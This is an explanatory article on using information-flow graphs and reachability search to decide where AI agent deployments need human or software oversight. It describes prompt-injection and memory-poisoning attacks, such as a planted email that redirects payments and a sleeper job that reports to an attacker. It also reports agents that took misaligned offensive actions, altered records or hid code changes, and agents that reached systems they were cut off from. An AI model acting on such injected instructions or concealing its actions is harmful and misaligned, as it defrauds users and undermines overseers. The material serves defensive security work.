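# Using Information-Flow Reachability to Decide Which Parts of an AI Agent Deployment Need Oversight

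## Agent deployments, influence and the oversight question

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a search engine, database query or payment service, and using the results to choose its next step. A typical deployment connects the agent to mailboxes, shared files, other agents and ordinary programs, so what the agent writes in one place can turn up, changed or unchanged, in many others. Information-flow analysis, a branch of computer security that dates from the 1970s, studies where data can travel inside a system and what it can affect there. It offers a way to decide which components of an agent deployment need oversight. A component is any model, tool, memory store, database, program or other part, including a person, that can send or receive information. Oversight is a check by a person or independent software that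 can see, stop or reverse what a component does.

### The agent loop

In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) define agents as hybrids of AI models and conventional software. An agent usually consists of one or more language models, a memory, a set of tools, and the outside environment that the tools interact with. Retrieval tools bring in information, for instance by searching the web or opening a file. Execution tools change something by writing files, sending emails or running commands.

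These parts work in a cycle called the agent loop, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The software around the model keeps a conversation history, a list of messages that begins with the developer's standing instructions and the user's task. It sends the whole history to the model along with a description of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a structured request to call a tool with particular arguments. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the result to the history and sends the history back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer.

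The surrounding program, rather than the model, executes tool calls, so the moment before a call is a natural place for a check. Every tool result also stays in the history, so a web page the agent fetched at step 2 is still among the model's inputs at step 40.

Some agents also have persistent memory, which survives from one session to the next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS that exploited this kind of memory. The attacker used text in an untrusted document or website to plant instructions in the app's "Memories" feature. The app then sent all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server, whether or not they involved the original document.

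### Prompt injection

The ChatGPT attack was a prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the flaw to how developers build applications. They join their own instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt, then treat the model's response as though a firm boundary had separated the two. Suppose a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in theirs telling the model to approve it for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something the system later processes.

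The article's title makes a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets input as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent safeguard. A model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the text so far, and nothing in that process inherently separates instructions from data. Training and careful marking of outside content make attacks harder but don't rule them out. Designers should therefore assume that an attack could be as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

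### The oversight question

One response is to have a person approve every consequential action, meaning every tool call whose effect matters enough that operators must prevent or check untrusted influence over it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. It recommends that people make decisions at defined intervention points, which deployers choose based on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an engineering article on securing agents, adds that routine human approval "scales poorly, erodes vigilance" and removes the autonomy that made the agent useful. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who face too many approval prompts stop giving them proper attention.

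Someone has to decide which components can go unchecked. Under an information-flow reachability criterion, a component can go unchecked if nothing untrusted can influence it, or if it cannot influence anything that could do harm. A clean record is a poor basis for this decision when an attacker may be waiting for the right moment. Many permission systems rely on a component's lack of dangerous tools, but that is also inadequate, as a small example shows.

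### A small company's deployment

A hypothetical company runs two agents. The first, an assistant, reads the company inbox and a list of approved suppliers. It files tickets and writes notes, which it rereads later. The second, a bookkeeping agent, works from those notes and calls a payment tool. Each night, a scheduled program with no language model reads the ticket table and posts a few summary figures to a finance dashboard, which also receives payroll data.

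| From | To | Items per day |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Assistant | 1,000 |
| Supplier list | Assistant | reference data, no count |
| Assistant | Notes | 400 |
| Notes | Assistant | 400 |
| Notes | Bookkeeping agent | 60 |
| Bookkeeping agent | Payment tool | 25 |
| Assistant | Ticket table | 200 |
| Ticket table | Nightly job | 200 |
| Nightly job | Finance dashboard | 5 |
| Payroll | Finance dashboard | reference data, no count |

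The table describes a flow graph, a directed graph whose nodes are components and whose edges show where information can pass directly. Nothing in the deployment sends information to the supplier list or payroll. The assistant has no permission to pay anyone.

The daily counts matter because the time a check takes is proportional to the traffic it covers. At one minute per item, reading every incoming email would take a reviewer nearly 17 hours a day, and reading every payment request would take 25 minutes.

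### Permission and influence

The assistant has no tools that can move the company's money, but it can still influence payments. Suppose an email arrives, apparently from a known supplier, with new bank details. The assistant summarises it in a note. The bookkeeping agent reads the note with the day's invoices and sends the money to the new account. The assistant stays within its permissions, and the payment tool receives a valid request from an agent authorised to make one.

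Permission covers what a component may call or open directly. Influence is wider, and A influences B if changing what A does could change what B does. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) drew this distinction for conventional software and called the wider notion "authority". In its example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission. What Bob can achieve therefore depends on both the arrangement of permissions and how Alice behaves. Nobody can predict behaviour in general, but the arrangement alone gives a cautious bound, which can reliably rule an outcome out but can only show that other outcomes may be possible. For the company, the equivalent bound is reach, the set of components found by following edges from a given starting point, which a short graph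 search can compute.

Later writers use the word "authority" differently. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) use it to mean the scope of resources someone may access and effects they may produce. They point out that information can influence an agent's decisions without granting any authority in this sense. A retrieved document may supply facts for a report, but it doesn't authorize sending the report to anyone else.

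Computer scientists noticed the gap long before AI agents existed. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning observed that most access controls govern immediate access to an object and ignore the information-flow paths that a collection of access rights opens up. In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (2003), Sabelfeld and Myers made the related point that access control restricts the release of information but does not control where it goes afterwards.

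Agents widen the gap because one agent can recruit another in plain language. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates an attack in which a search agent, whose only tool is web search, broadcasts a request to the other agents on the same system, and a smart-lock agent unlocks the front door. In 2025 AppOmni, a security company that sells monitoring for commercial agent platforms, found the same weakness in ServiceNow's Now Assist. In its test, a user with few rights wrote a ticket containing hidden instructions. When an administrator set a harmless ticket-sorting agent to work on the ticket, that agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied a record the user could not open into one the user could open. ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended under the default configuration.

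*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a path similar to the bookkeeping one. A user authorises an agent only to summarise invoices from an inbox, but a message there contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only limit, and the payment service authenticates the caller and makes the payment. The service cannot detect that an email prompted the call. The paper therefore uses two separate graphs, one showing who delegated authority to whom and the other showing where content came from and where it can flow. The inbox belongs in both because it is a tool that the agent may query and a source of untrusted text.

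Permission settings can mislead even for a single agent, because a restriction prevents an outcome only if it blocks every way the agent could bring it about. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and worked out which ones coding agents could bring about under different settings. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks its main agent from ordinary file editing but still lets it use the command line, and the agent can bring about the same 537 outcomes as in the unrestricted Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the command line, and its agent can bring about only 76.

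### Two kinds of distrust

A source is a component whose content or behaviour the operator does not trust and whose influence they want to trace. A sink is a component where influence could do harm. The payment tool is a sink, and so is the finance dashboard if managers act on its figures.

The choice of source depends on what the operator distrusts. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the model and its configuration are trustworthy, but that an attacker can tamper with the data that tools fetch. Under these assumptions, the company's source is the inbox, and an assistant that had read only the supplier list would not be a concern.

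*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* extends the distrust to the model itself, just as an operating system doesn't assume that any program will behave well. The security rules should hold whether a prohibited action results from manipulation, error or misaligned objectives. Recent evidence supports some caution. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models took misaligned actions during cybersecurity exercises. When investigators edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. The models never concealed what they had done, and the company considers such misaligned actions unlikely in ordinary use. Separate case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog are more troubling on concealment, since they include agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled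 a transcript.

If the company distrusts the assistant's model, the assistant is a source even when no email arrives. The bookkeeping agent also runs on a model, and if an operator distrusts that model, the agent is a source one edge away from the payment tool. Even thorough inbox screening does not protect against that source.

### Labels and lattices

Software can trace influence through a running system by attaching labels to each piece of data. A confidentiality label records who may read the data, and an integrity label records who may have influenced it. Confidentiality keeps information from flowing to the wrong destinations, and integrity keeps it from flowing in from the wrong sources, a symmetry that Sabelfeld and Myers credit to Biba.

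The simplest scheme has two confidentiality levels, L (public) and H (secret), and two integrity levels, T (trusted) and U (untrusted). It permits L ⊑ H and T ⊑ U, where ⊑ means "may flow to". Public data may enter a secret file, and trusted data may mix into an untrusted document, but flows in the opposite directions are forbidden.

Data made from several inputs takes the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. So L ⊔ H = H and T ⊔ U = U, and a summary of 99 trusted documents and one untrusted document is untrusted. Denning justified the rule by noting that if b is zero, the sum a + b is a copy of a, so a system that forbids copying a to some place cannot consistently allow the sum to go there. The flow relation must also be transitive, meaning that if A may flow to B and B to C, then A may flow to C. A sequence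 of steps is then secure whenever each step is secure. An ordering with these properties, in which every pair of labels has a join, forms a lattice.

Pairing the two scales gives four labels, from (T, L), the least restrictive, to (U, H), the most restrictive. In the company, the supplier list is (T, L) and payroll is (T, H). The inbox is (U, L), if we assume for simplicity that ordinary mail is not secret. After the assistant reads both the supplier list and the inbox, its context has the label (T, L) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, L). A document that combined payroll figures with text from an email would be (U, H).

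Labels can also name people. In an example from Microsoft, an agent working for Alex reads a message from Priya with a preview of quarterly sales, and then a message from Marco, who may not see the figures yet. The first message is labeled with the people who may read it, Alex and Priya, and the second with Alex and Marco. A reply that draws on both messages may be read only by people on both lists, which leaves Alex, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own initiative. Integrity labels list the people who could have written to the data, and they combine by union because anyone who could have written to either input may have influenced the result.

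Integrity does not exactly mirror confidentiality. As Sabelfeld and Myers note, a system can damage integrity without any outside interaction, by computing something wrongly. Joining the labels of the inputs therefore accounts for distrust of outside content but not distrust of the model. An operator who distrusts the model has to give it its own integrity label, U, and include that label in every join. Supplier details that pass through such an assistant are then labelled untrusted, even though the list they came from was trusted.

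## Building the flow graph and computing reach

Most of the difficulty is in drawing the flow graph correctly. An operator has to decide what counts as a component and which way information moves across each connection. The search that then computes reach is simple, and a computer can run it on thousands of components almost instantly.

### Nodes and edges

Every component becomes a node. This includes passive stores, because a note the assistant writes on Monday can influence a payment on Friday. The nightly job is also a node, although it contains no language model.

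In Denning's model, a node can be a whole file or a single program variable, so whoever builds the graph chooses the level of detail. Merging two nodes never removes a path, but it can create false ones. If the company drew its notes, ticket table and finance dashboard as one node called "database", payroll would appear to reach the payment tool through the database and the bookkeeping agent.

Edges come from a short list of events:

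| Event | Edge |
|---|---|
| An agent sends arguments to a tool | Agent → tool |
| A tool returns a result | Tool → agent |
| An agent writes to memory | Agent → memory |
| An agent reads from memory | Memory → agent |
| An agent delegates a task | First agent → second agent |
| The second agent reports back | Second agent → first agent |

In a flow graph, a read arrow runs from the file to the agent, the direction the content moves. It is easy to draw this arrow backwards, because in a permissions diagram both read and write arrows run from the agent, which holds the rights, to the file.

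*The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) gives an example of why the direction of the read arrows matters. Two users, Baker and Charlie, share a mailbox file. Charlie copies a private file into it, and Baker reads the copy. On a permission diagram, both users' arrows end at the mailbox, so no chain of arrows connects Charlie to Baker. Reversing the read arrows gives the path the information takes, from the private file to Charlie, then to the mailbox and on to Baker.

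Some calls move information both ways and need an edge in each direction. An agent that fetches a web page receives text, but the address it requests also carries information to whoever runs the site. The company's payment tool would need an edge back to the bookkeeping agent if it returned a confirmation for the agent to read.

### Breadth-first search

The standard way to compute reach is breadth-first search, which works outwards from the source:

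1. Mark the source and put it in a queue.
2. Take the first component out of the queue and follow each edge that leaves it. If an edge leads to an unmarked component, mark that component, record where the edge came from, and add the component to the back of the queue.
3. Repeat step 2 until the queue is empty. The marked components, apart from the source, are its reach.

Starting from the company's inbox, the search runs as follows:

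| Taken from the queue | Newly marked |
|---|---|
| Inbox | Assistant |
| Assistant | Notes, ticket table |
| Notes | Bookkeeping agent |
| Ticket table | Nightly job |
| Bookkeeping agent | Payment tool |
| Nightly job | Finance dashboard |
| Payment tool | None |
| Finance dashboard | None |

In the graph, information from the inbox can reach seven components, including the payment tool. It can't reach the supplier list or payroll, because they receive nothing from other components. If the graph is missing connections, information from the inbox might still reach them.

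The records from step 2 also give a shortest path to each component. For the payment tool, the path runs from the inbox through the assistant, the notes and the bookkeeping agent, which is the route the false bank details took.

Each component enters the queue at most once, and the search follows each edge at most once. The running time for V components and E edges is therefore O(V + E), which grows in proportion to the size of the graph. An operator with several sources can put them all in the queue at the start. Following the edges backwards from a sink finds everything that can influence it. For example, the bookkeeping agent, the notes, the assistant, the inbox and the supplier list can all influence the payment tool.

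### Why the search can ignore behaviour

The search makes no use of what a component does with its inputs, and Denning's 1976 paper explains the advantage of being this blunt.

The main difficulty Denning identified is that a program can pass on information without copying it. Suppose b is nonzero before the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0" runs. Anyone who sees b afterwards can tell whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Denning called this an implicit flow, and called copying a value an explicit flow. An agent produces an implicit flow whenever its input affects which tool it calls. If the assistant files a ticket only when an email mentions a merger, anyone who sees the ticket can tell that the email mentioned one.

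Software that updates labels only when a value changes can miss such flows. Denning gives an example by Fenton with three true-or-false variables. Variable a is secret, while b and c start as false with public labels. The program first sets c to true if a is false, then sets b to true if c is false. If a is true, c never changes and keeps its public label, so b becomes true with a public label. If a is false, c becomes true and takes a secret label, but b stays false and public. In both cases b ends up equal to a and labelled public, so anyone allowed to read public data can learn the value of a.

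Two systems of the period avoided the problem by controlling access. Each process p had a fixed security class. It could read an object a only if a's class could flow to p's, and write to an object b only if p's class could flow to b's. Information could therefore pass from a to b through p only if their classes satisfied a ⊑ p ⊑ b, whether p copied the information or reacted to it. Reachability also covers both cases, because it counts every possible route through a component.

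### When permissions can change

Breadth-first search assumes that the edges stay fixed. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed that reach is much harder to compute if components can change one another's permissions. The paper models permissions as a table with a row for each subject (an active component, such as a running program) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then runs a series of basic operations that add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. The system is unsafe for a given right if some sequence of commands could put that right in a cell that did not already contain it.

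Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every such system. Their proof builds a set of permissions that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape is a subject that owns the next one. The symbol in a cell is a right the subject holds over itself, and another right marks the machine's position and current state. A command carries out each move of the machine, creating a new subject when the machine moves past the last cell created. The right that represents the machine's final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict this for every machine, so no algorithm can decide safety for every such system.

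The take-grant model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder introduced in the same year, replaces arbitrary commands with four fixed rules:

- **Take:** a subject with the "take" right over y can acquire any right that y holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with the "grant" right over y can give y any right that the subject holds.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new component and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up rights it holds.

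Bishop and Snyder extended the model from rights to information. They proved that when rights are fixed, x can learn what y contains if and only if x may read y directly or a chain of reads and writes by active components carries information from y to x. Once the read arrows point in the direction information flows, this is ordinary reachability, which they note breadth-first search can test. They also found a linear-time test for the harder case in which rights can change. Bishop (1988) points out in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* that these tests stay linear even if subjects can create any number of new components, because the conditions refer only to the original graph.

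The restrictions on change determine how hard the question is:

| What can change | Deciding what is possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Linear time |
| Rights, under the take-grant rules | Linear time |
| Rights, by commands that each perform one operation | An algorithm exists |
| Rights, by any commands that create nothing | An algorithm exists but is probably very slow |
| Rights, by any commands, including creation | No general algorithm |

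Unlimited creation alone does not make safety undecidable, since take-grant allows it. The undecidability proof also needs commands that a designer can tailor to particular combinations of rights and that make several changes in one step. Allowing only one operation per command removes that power, but Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected a faulty assumption in the 1976 proof about how hard this case is. Take-grant has a different limitation, which is that a subject with the grant right can pass on any right it holds, and the model provides no way to forbid it from passing on a particular one.

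The company's graph belongs in the first row of the table as long as its agents cannot add tools or change access.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, prove a similar impossibility result for AI agents. They imagine an agent instructed to simulate a given program and delete the root directory if that program ever stops. A checker that could always tell whether an agent would attempt a forbidden action could then tell whether any given program stops, which is impossible. They conclude that static access control cannot govern agents, but this goes further than the proof, which is about predicting what an agent will attempt. Software can refuse a forbidden call without predicting it. Reachability analysis checks only whether a route exists, and an agent with no route to a deletion tool cannot delete anything through that tool.

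### Extracting the graph from source code

A person can draw the company's graph by hand, but larger deployments call for software. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that builds graphs from agent programs' source code. Conventional code analysis follows function calls and assignments, which often do not show how agents connect. In one of the paper's examples, a research agent with a web-search tool can hand over to an operations agent with an email tool. The developer only lists the tools and the handover as settings, and the framework (the library used to build the agents) makes the connections when the program runs. AgentFlow therefore includes a description of what 143 constructs in five popular frameworks do.

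Its output, an agent dependency graph, has six kinds of node: agents, prompts, models, tools and other capabilities, memory, and control policies such as approval rules. Three sets of edges connect them:

- **Component edges** record which prompts, models, tools and memory belong to each agent. They have no direction.
- **Control-flow edges** run from an agent to the tools it may call and the agents it may hand over to, passing through any approval rule on the way.
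- **Data-flow edges** show where information can go through prompts, tool arguments, tool results, messages, memory writes and memory reads.

The data-flow edges closely match a flow graph as defined here. Because reads and writes are separate, one agent's write to a shared memory and another's read from it form a path between the two agents.

Wang and colleagues use the graph to search for prompt-to-tool risks. Their query reports a prompt, an agent and a sensitive tool if information from the prompt can reach the agent along data-flow edges, the agent can reach the tool along control-flow edges, and the agent supplies the tool's arguments. As defined, the query also reports tools that are subject to an approval rule. It starts only from prompts, so the company would have to adapt it to start from the inbox, using the tool-result edges already in the graph.

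The researchers ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub. Half took less than about 14 seconds to analyse, and 95% took less than 164 seconds. The tool reported 4,357 separate findings of prompt-to-tool risks across 238 projects (4.4%). The most common risk, found in 129 projects, was sending information outside the system.

Two of the researchers then checked a sample of 100 reports against the source code and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path was valid but led to a tool that was less dangerous than AgentFlow had rated it, such as one that could only read from a database. The path was therefore valid in 98 of the 100 reports, and most of the errors came from deciding which tools counted as sinks.

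They also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported risk, and found that AgentFlow had missed a risk in nine of them. Common causes were custom wrappers around commands and tools that a program attached at runtime. These misses matter more than the false alarms to an operator deciding what can go unchecked, because a missing edge can leave a dangerous component with no oversight, while a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time.

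On a sample of 60 projects, AgentFlow found a median of 28 edges per project, while the existing tools Agentic Radar and Agent-Wiz found medians of two and zero. Neither existing tool found any data-flow edges. The researchers did not compare these counts with a complete, independently drawn graph.

### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, developed a related method called toxic flow analysis. It checks for the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read untrusted content, access private data and send information out. Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack in which someone planted instructions in a GitHub issue (a public comment thread), and an agent that read the issue leaked data from a repository it could access.

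Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes a two-step analysis. The software first builds a graph of the orders in which an agent might use its tools, and labels each tool by how trustworthy its content is, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. It then finds and scores the sequences that would violate security. The analysis can use both the agent's configuration and records of what the agent does when running.

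If any tool can follow any other, one pass through an agent's tool list is enough to find the trifecta, because the agent is exposed as soon as its tools together include all three abilities. Invariant Labs argues that a proper assessment must consider every possible combination of tools, since an agent can choose any of them as it runs. An agent with 20 tools has more than a million combinations, but finding the trifecta does not require listing them.

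In their descriptions, the developers do not explain how the scores are calculated, and they report no detection or false-alarm rates. They released the method in July 2025 as an early preview within a scanning tool. That November, Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) rated it "Assess" and described it as "still in its early stages".

The three-part pattern also describes only data theft. The false bank details harm the company without any private data leaving, so a scan for this pattern alone would miss the attack, while a search from the inbox to the payment tool finds it.

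### Possible and actual influence

An edge means that influence is possible, though it may never happen. Bishop makes this point about take-grant graphs, where a path shows that information could move, though the transfer "may, or may not, have occurred". For safety, his analysis assumes that it has. Computer scientists call this over-approximation. The graph should include every flow that could happen, even if that means including some that never will.

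*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) applies the same reasoning to checks on an agent's configuration before it runs. In its example, an agent can issue refunds but should first confirm that the customer has returned the item. A checker explores the states the agent could enter and warns if the agent could issue a refund before it has evidence of the return. A warning means that the configuration permits a bad run, even if none has happened. This check is finer than component-level reach, which shows only that the agent can call the refund tool, not whether it could do so too early.

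Combining edges into paths also causes over-approximation, because reach is transitive and influence need not be. Suppose the assistant wrote its notes entirely from the supplier list and used emails only to file tickets. The inbox would influence the assistant, and the assistant would influence the notes, but nothing in an email could change the notes. The graph would still show a path from the inbox to the payment tool.

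If the assistant were an ordinary program, an engineer might remove that false path by inspecting the code and splitting the assistant into two nodes, one for each task. A language model that receives the emails and the supplier list in the same prompt cannot be split this way, so the path has to stay in the graph.

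## Memory, changing tools and missing edges

The company's graph lists ten components and ten connections, and the search treats both lists as complete and permanent. This is rarely true of real deployments. Text that an agent stored weeks ago can affect what it does today, some agents gain new tools while they run, and some connections are missing from the graph.

### Influence that waits in memory

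Suppose the email with the false bank details arrives on Monday. The assistant writes a note about them, and the bookkeeping agent opens the note on Friday, when the supplier's invoice falls due. Because the notes are a node, the company's graph shows the path from the inbox to that payment. But the same path covers every other payment the company makes, including those it made before the email arrived.

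Dated events give a finer answer. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, define time-respecting taint, which their software uses to stop a fault from spreading after an alert. The nodes in their graph are single runs of an agent and single versions of a stored item, rather than whole components. A node v is tainted if it is one of the starting points X₀, or if it used a tainted node u no earlier than the moment u became tainted:

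taint(v) ⟺ v ∈ X₀, or some edge u → v has taint(u) and t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u → v)

With a log sorted by time, one pass is enough to compute this. Whenever a tainted node passes something on, the software marks the recipient. Here is the rule applied to the false email:

| Time | Event | Tainted? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Assistant reads the supplier list and writes note 1 | No |
| Monday 10:00 | Bookkeeping agent reads note 1 and makes a payment | No |
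| Monday 11:00 | Assistant reads the false email and writes note 2 | Yes |
| Friday 10:00 | Bookkeeping agent reads note 2 and makes a payment | Yes |

Static reach covers both payments. Time-respecting taint clears Monday's payment, so an investigator has only one to reverse. But this more precise result is only available afterwards. On Monday morning nobody knows which note the bookkeeping agent will open on Friday, so an operator deciding in advance where to put checks still needs static reach.

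The advantage also shrinks when agents remember a lot. A new run starts clean only if nothing carries over from the last one, so AIRLOCK adds an edge between consecutive runs that share a conversation or memory. It counts every input to a run as used unless the run declares which ones it used. In one test, a household assistant read a device schedule with a corrupted entry, and shared memory then tainted every later turn. Fifteen seconds after the assistant began taking requests, 15 of 81 tasks were tainted in the median run. A separate automation agent that never read the schedule stayed clean.

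The company's assistant reads a thousand emails a day and rereads its own notes. If the company distrusts the whole inbox rather than one email, nearly every run is tainted within minutes of the first delivery, and the dated method gives almost the same answer as the static one. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) models this persistence with simulated agents that never lose a label once they pick it up.

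### Keeping provenance with stored items

Tracing a Friday payment back to a Monday email requires a record of where each stored item came from. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, examined two always-on personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, and found that neither enforces such a record by default. They call the resulting attack a sleeper channel. Untrusted content enters at time T₀ and survives as a memory, a scheduled job, a changed file or a skill (a reusable procedure the agent can load). It takes effect at a later time T₁, with no further contact from the attacker. In their fictional opening scenario, a member of a Telegram group asks a woman's agent to install a news skill. Three weeks later she asks for a tax summary by email, and the agent also forwards her last fifty messages to an unfamiliar address.

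In the main example, an attack gets past OpenClaw's rule that only the owner may create scheduled jobs. An attacker emails a tip about a "daily health-check" that includes a web address, and the agent summarises the email into its memory. Days later the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email. The agent recalls the note and creates a job that reports to the attacker's address. OpenClaw accepts the job because the request came from the owner.

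OpenClaw marks outside content and warns the model about it. Maloyan and Namiot gave an unnamed frontier model the warning, the marked note and the owner's request for the job, and in 19 of 20 trials the model produced a valid job with the attacker's address. A two-stage version of the test ended the same way in seven of ten trials. The samples are small and come from a simplified set-up, but the failure rates are too high to rely on the marking and warning as a barrier.

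Their proposed defence therefore puts the check outside the model. Each item carries tags that name the channel, person and device it came from, and anything derived from several items takes the union of their tags:

Π(f(b₁, …, bₙ)) = ⋃ᵢ (τ(bᵢ) ∪ Π(bᵢ))

Here τ(b) is the set of tags that b received on arrival, and Π(b) is the set it has accumulated. Integrity labels that list people combine in the same way, but keeping the tags on an item after the session ends is new. The text of a tool call is also an item and inherits the tags of everything in the model's context, so an agent cannot remove the attacker's tag by rewording the note.

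Ten hooks in the agent's software manage the tags. Five update tags when content arrives or moves in or out of memory and skills. The other five control actions whose effects leave the agent or outlast the session, such as sending a message or scheduling a job. An action goes ahead only if all the tags behind it are trusted, or if the owner has approved that exact action, for one use, through a channel the model cannot write to. The software refuses any state-changing operation that is not on its list and treats untagged items as untrusted.

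Maloyan and Namiot prove that no other action can get through, given seven assumptions. Four concern the security of approvals. The other three are that every read and write passes through a hook, the model cannot edit tags, and the software either lists everything that may have influenced an action or refuses the action. The assumption about reads and writes is the hardest to meet, and it amounts to assuming that the graph has no missing edges. Maloyan and Namiot have built five of the ten hooks around the scheduling path. Their code passes 42 tests, but 13 of those only confirm that the relevant lines of OpenClaw's source are at the locations given in the paper. They have not yet measured the defence in a working deployment.

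Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, apply a similar idea to memory that several agents share, and they do report measurements. Each record lists the sources and earlier records it came from. If a poisoned document produces one memory and an agent summarises that memory into another, the summary may look harmless, but the software can still trace it back to the document. Normally, an agent can read a new record only if it can also read all of its sources.

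When an agent searches the memory, the software first removes any records the agent isn't allowed to read. It then ranks the rest by relevance multiplied by a trust score, and an untrusted or poisoned ancestor cuts that score to a quarter. Before the agent acts, a final gate checks the ancestry again and blocks a high-risk action if any supporting memory has an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor.

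The test used 2,700 synthetic tasks and a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One of the comparison systems had the same information about each record but never looked at the record's parents, which makes it the best guide to what ancestry adds:

| Measure | MAP-Graph | Same information, no ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 1.52% | 20.81% |
| Successful poisoned-memory attacks | 0% | 36.44% |
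| Exactly correct decisions | 72.70% | 46.41% |

MAP-Graph also scored 94.96% on task success, but when the agent should not proceed, any cautious response counts as a success, even the wrong one. Removing the final gate raised unsafe actions to 27%, so careful retrieval did not make up for a missing check at the moment of action. Removing the permission filter let every attempted unauthorised read succeed but slightly improved task success, so a team tracking only task success would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

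Wang and colleagues ran each method once, with simulated actions, and their software cleared the graph between tasks. The benchmark therefore never tested a case where a note saved on Monday influences an action on Friday. Such long delays are the main reason for keeping provenance in memory, but neither project has yet measured how well it works over them.

### Tools that appear while the agent runs

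The search also relies on the company's agents being unable to add tools. Many agents can find and load tools partway through a session, so a graph drawn at the start may leave out tools they load later.

*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) offers two measures of how much a snapshot can miss. Both divide the components into two groups that should stay apart. The instantaneous cut is the number of edges between the groups at a given moment. The temporal cut is the number of distinct edges that appear between them at any time during a chosen period.

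Takashita's smallest example has four components, numbered 0 to 3, with 0 and 1 in one group and 2 and 3 in the other. The live edges are 0–1 and 2–3 at even-numbered steps, and 0–2 and 1–3 at odd-numbered steps. An inspector who looks only at an even step sees no edges between the groups, but information can go from 0 to 1 at that step and from 1 to 3 at the next. Keeping the groups apart permanently requires blocking both crossing edges, so the temporal cut is 2.

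To see how this applies to tools, Takashita asked a commercial coding agent to list everything available to it in one session. It listed 143 tools, of which 43 (30%) were visible at the start. The other 100 appeared only after a search operation that loads further tools. A graph based on the opening list would have left out most of the tools but no kind of effect, because the first 43, which included a command line, covered all ten of Takashita's categories of effect, from writing files to contacting people.

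The inventory covers one session of one agent, and the agent classified the tools itself from their descriptions, so 30% is not an estimate for agents in general. In this session, a graph that recorded effects such as "can send data over the network" would have stayed accurate for longer than one that recorded tool names. Where an agent can load tools from a known catalogue, it is safer to draw edges for the whole catalogue from the start. If the catalogue is open-ended, no complete list exists, so the operator has to restrict what the agent may load.

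Changes to ordinary code can also open new paths. Takashita wrote a trading application in which the AI chat feature must never place orders. Its original safety test searched one source file for forbidden function names, but one of those names appeared nowhere in the program, and the list omitted the functions that did place orders. Its replacement, a reachability test, starts wherever untrusted input enters, follows function calls through the code, and fails if they lead to a capability that a written map does not allow. Takashita planted eight holes in a copy of the application, such as a forbidden call made through a helper function. The reachability test caught all eight, and the name search caught two.

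Takashita wrote the application, the test and the holes, so that score is weak evidence about other software. On a second program, a note-taking application, the same test at first reported three functions that could reach something dangerous, when the true number was 11. The search was sound, but the graph was missing edges because the test had not followed one of the two ways in which parts of the program sent messages to each other, and had not recognised one style of module name.

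### Connections nobody drew

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had reached systems they were supposed to be cut off from.

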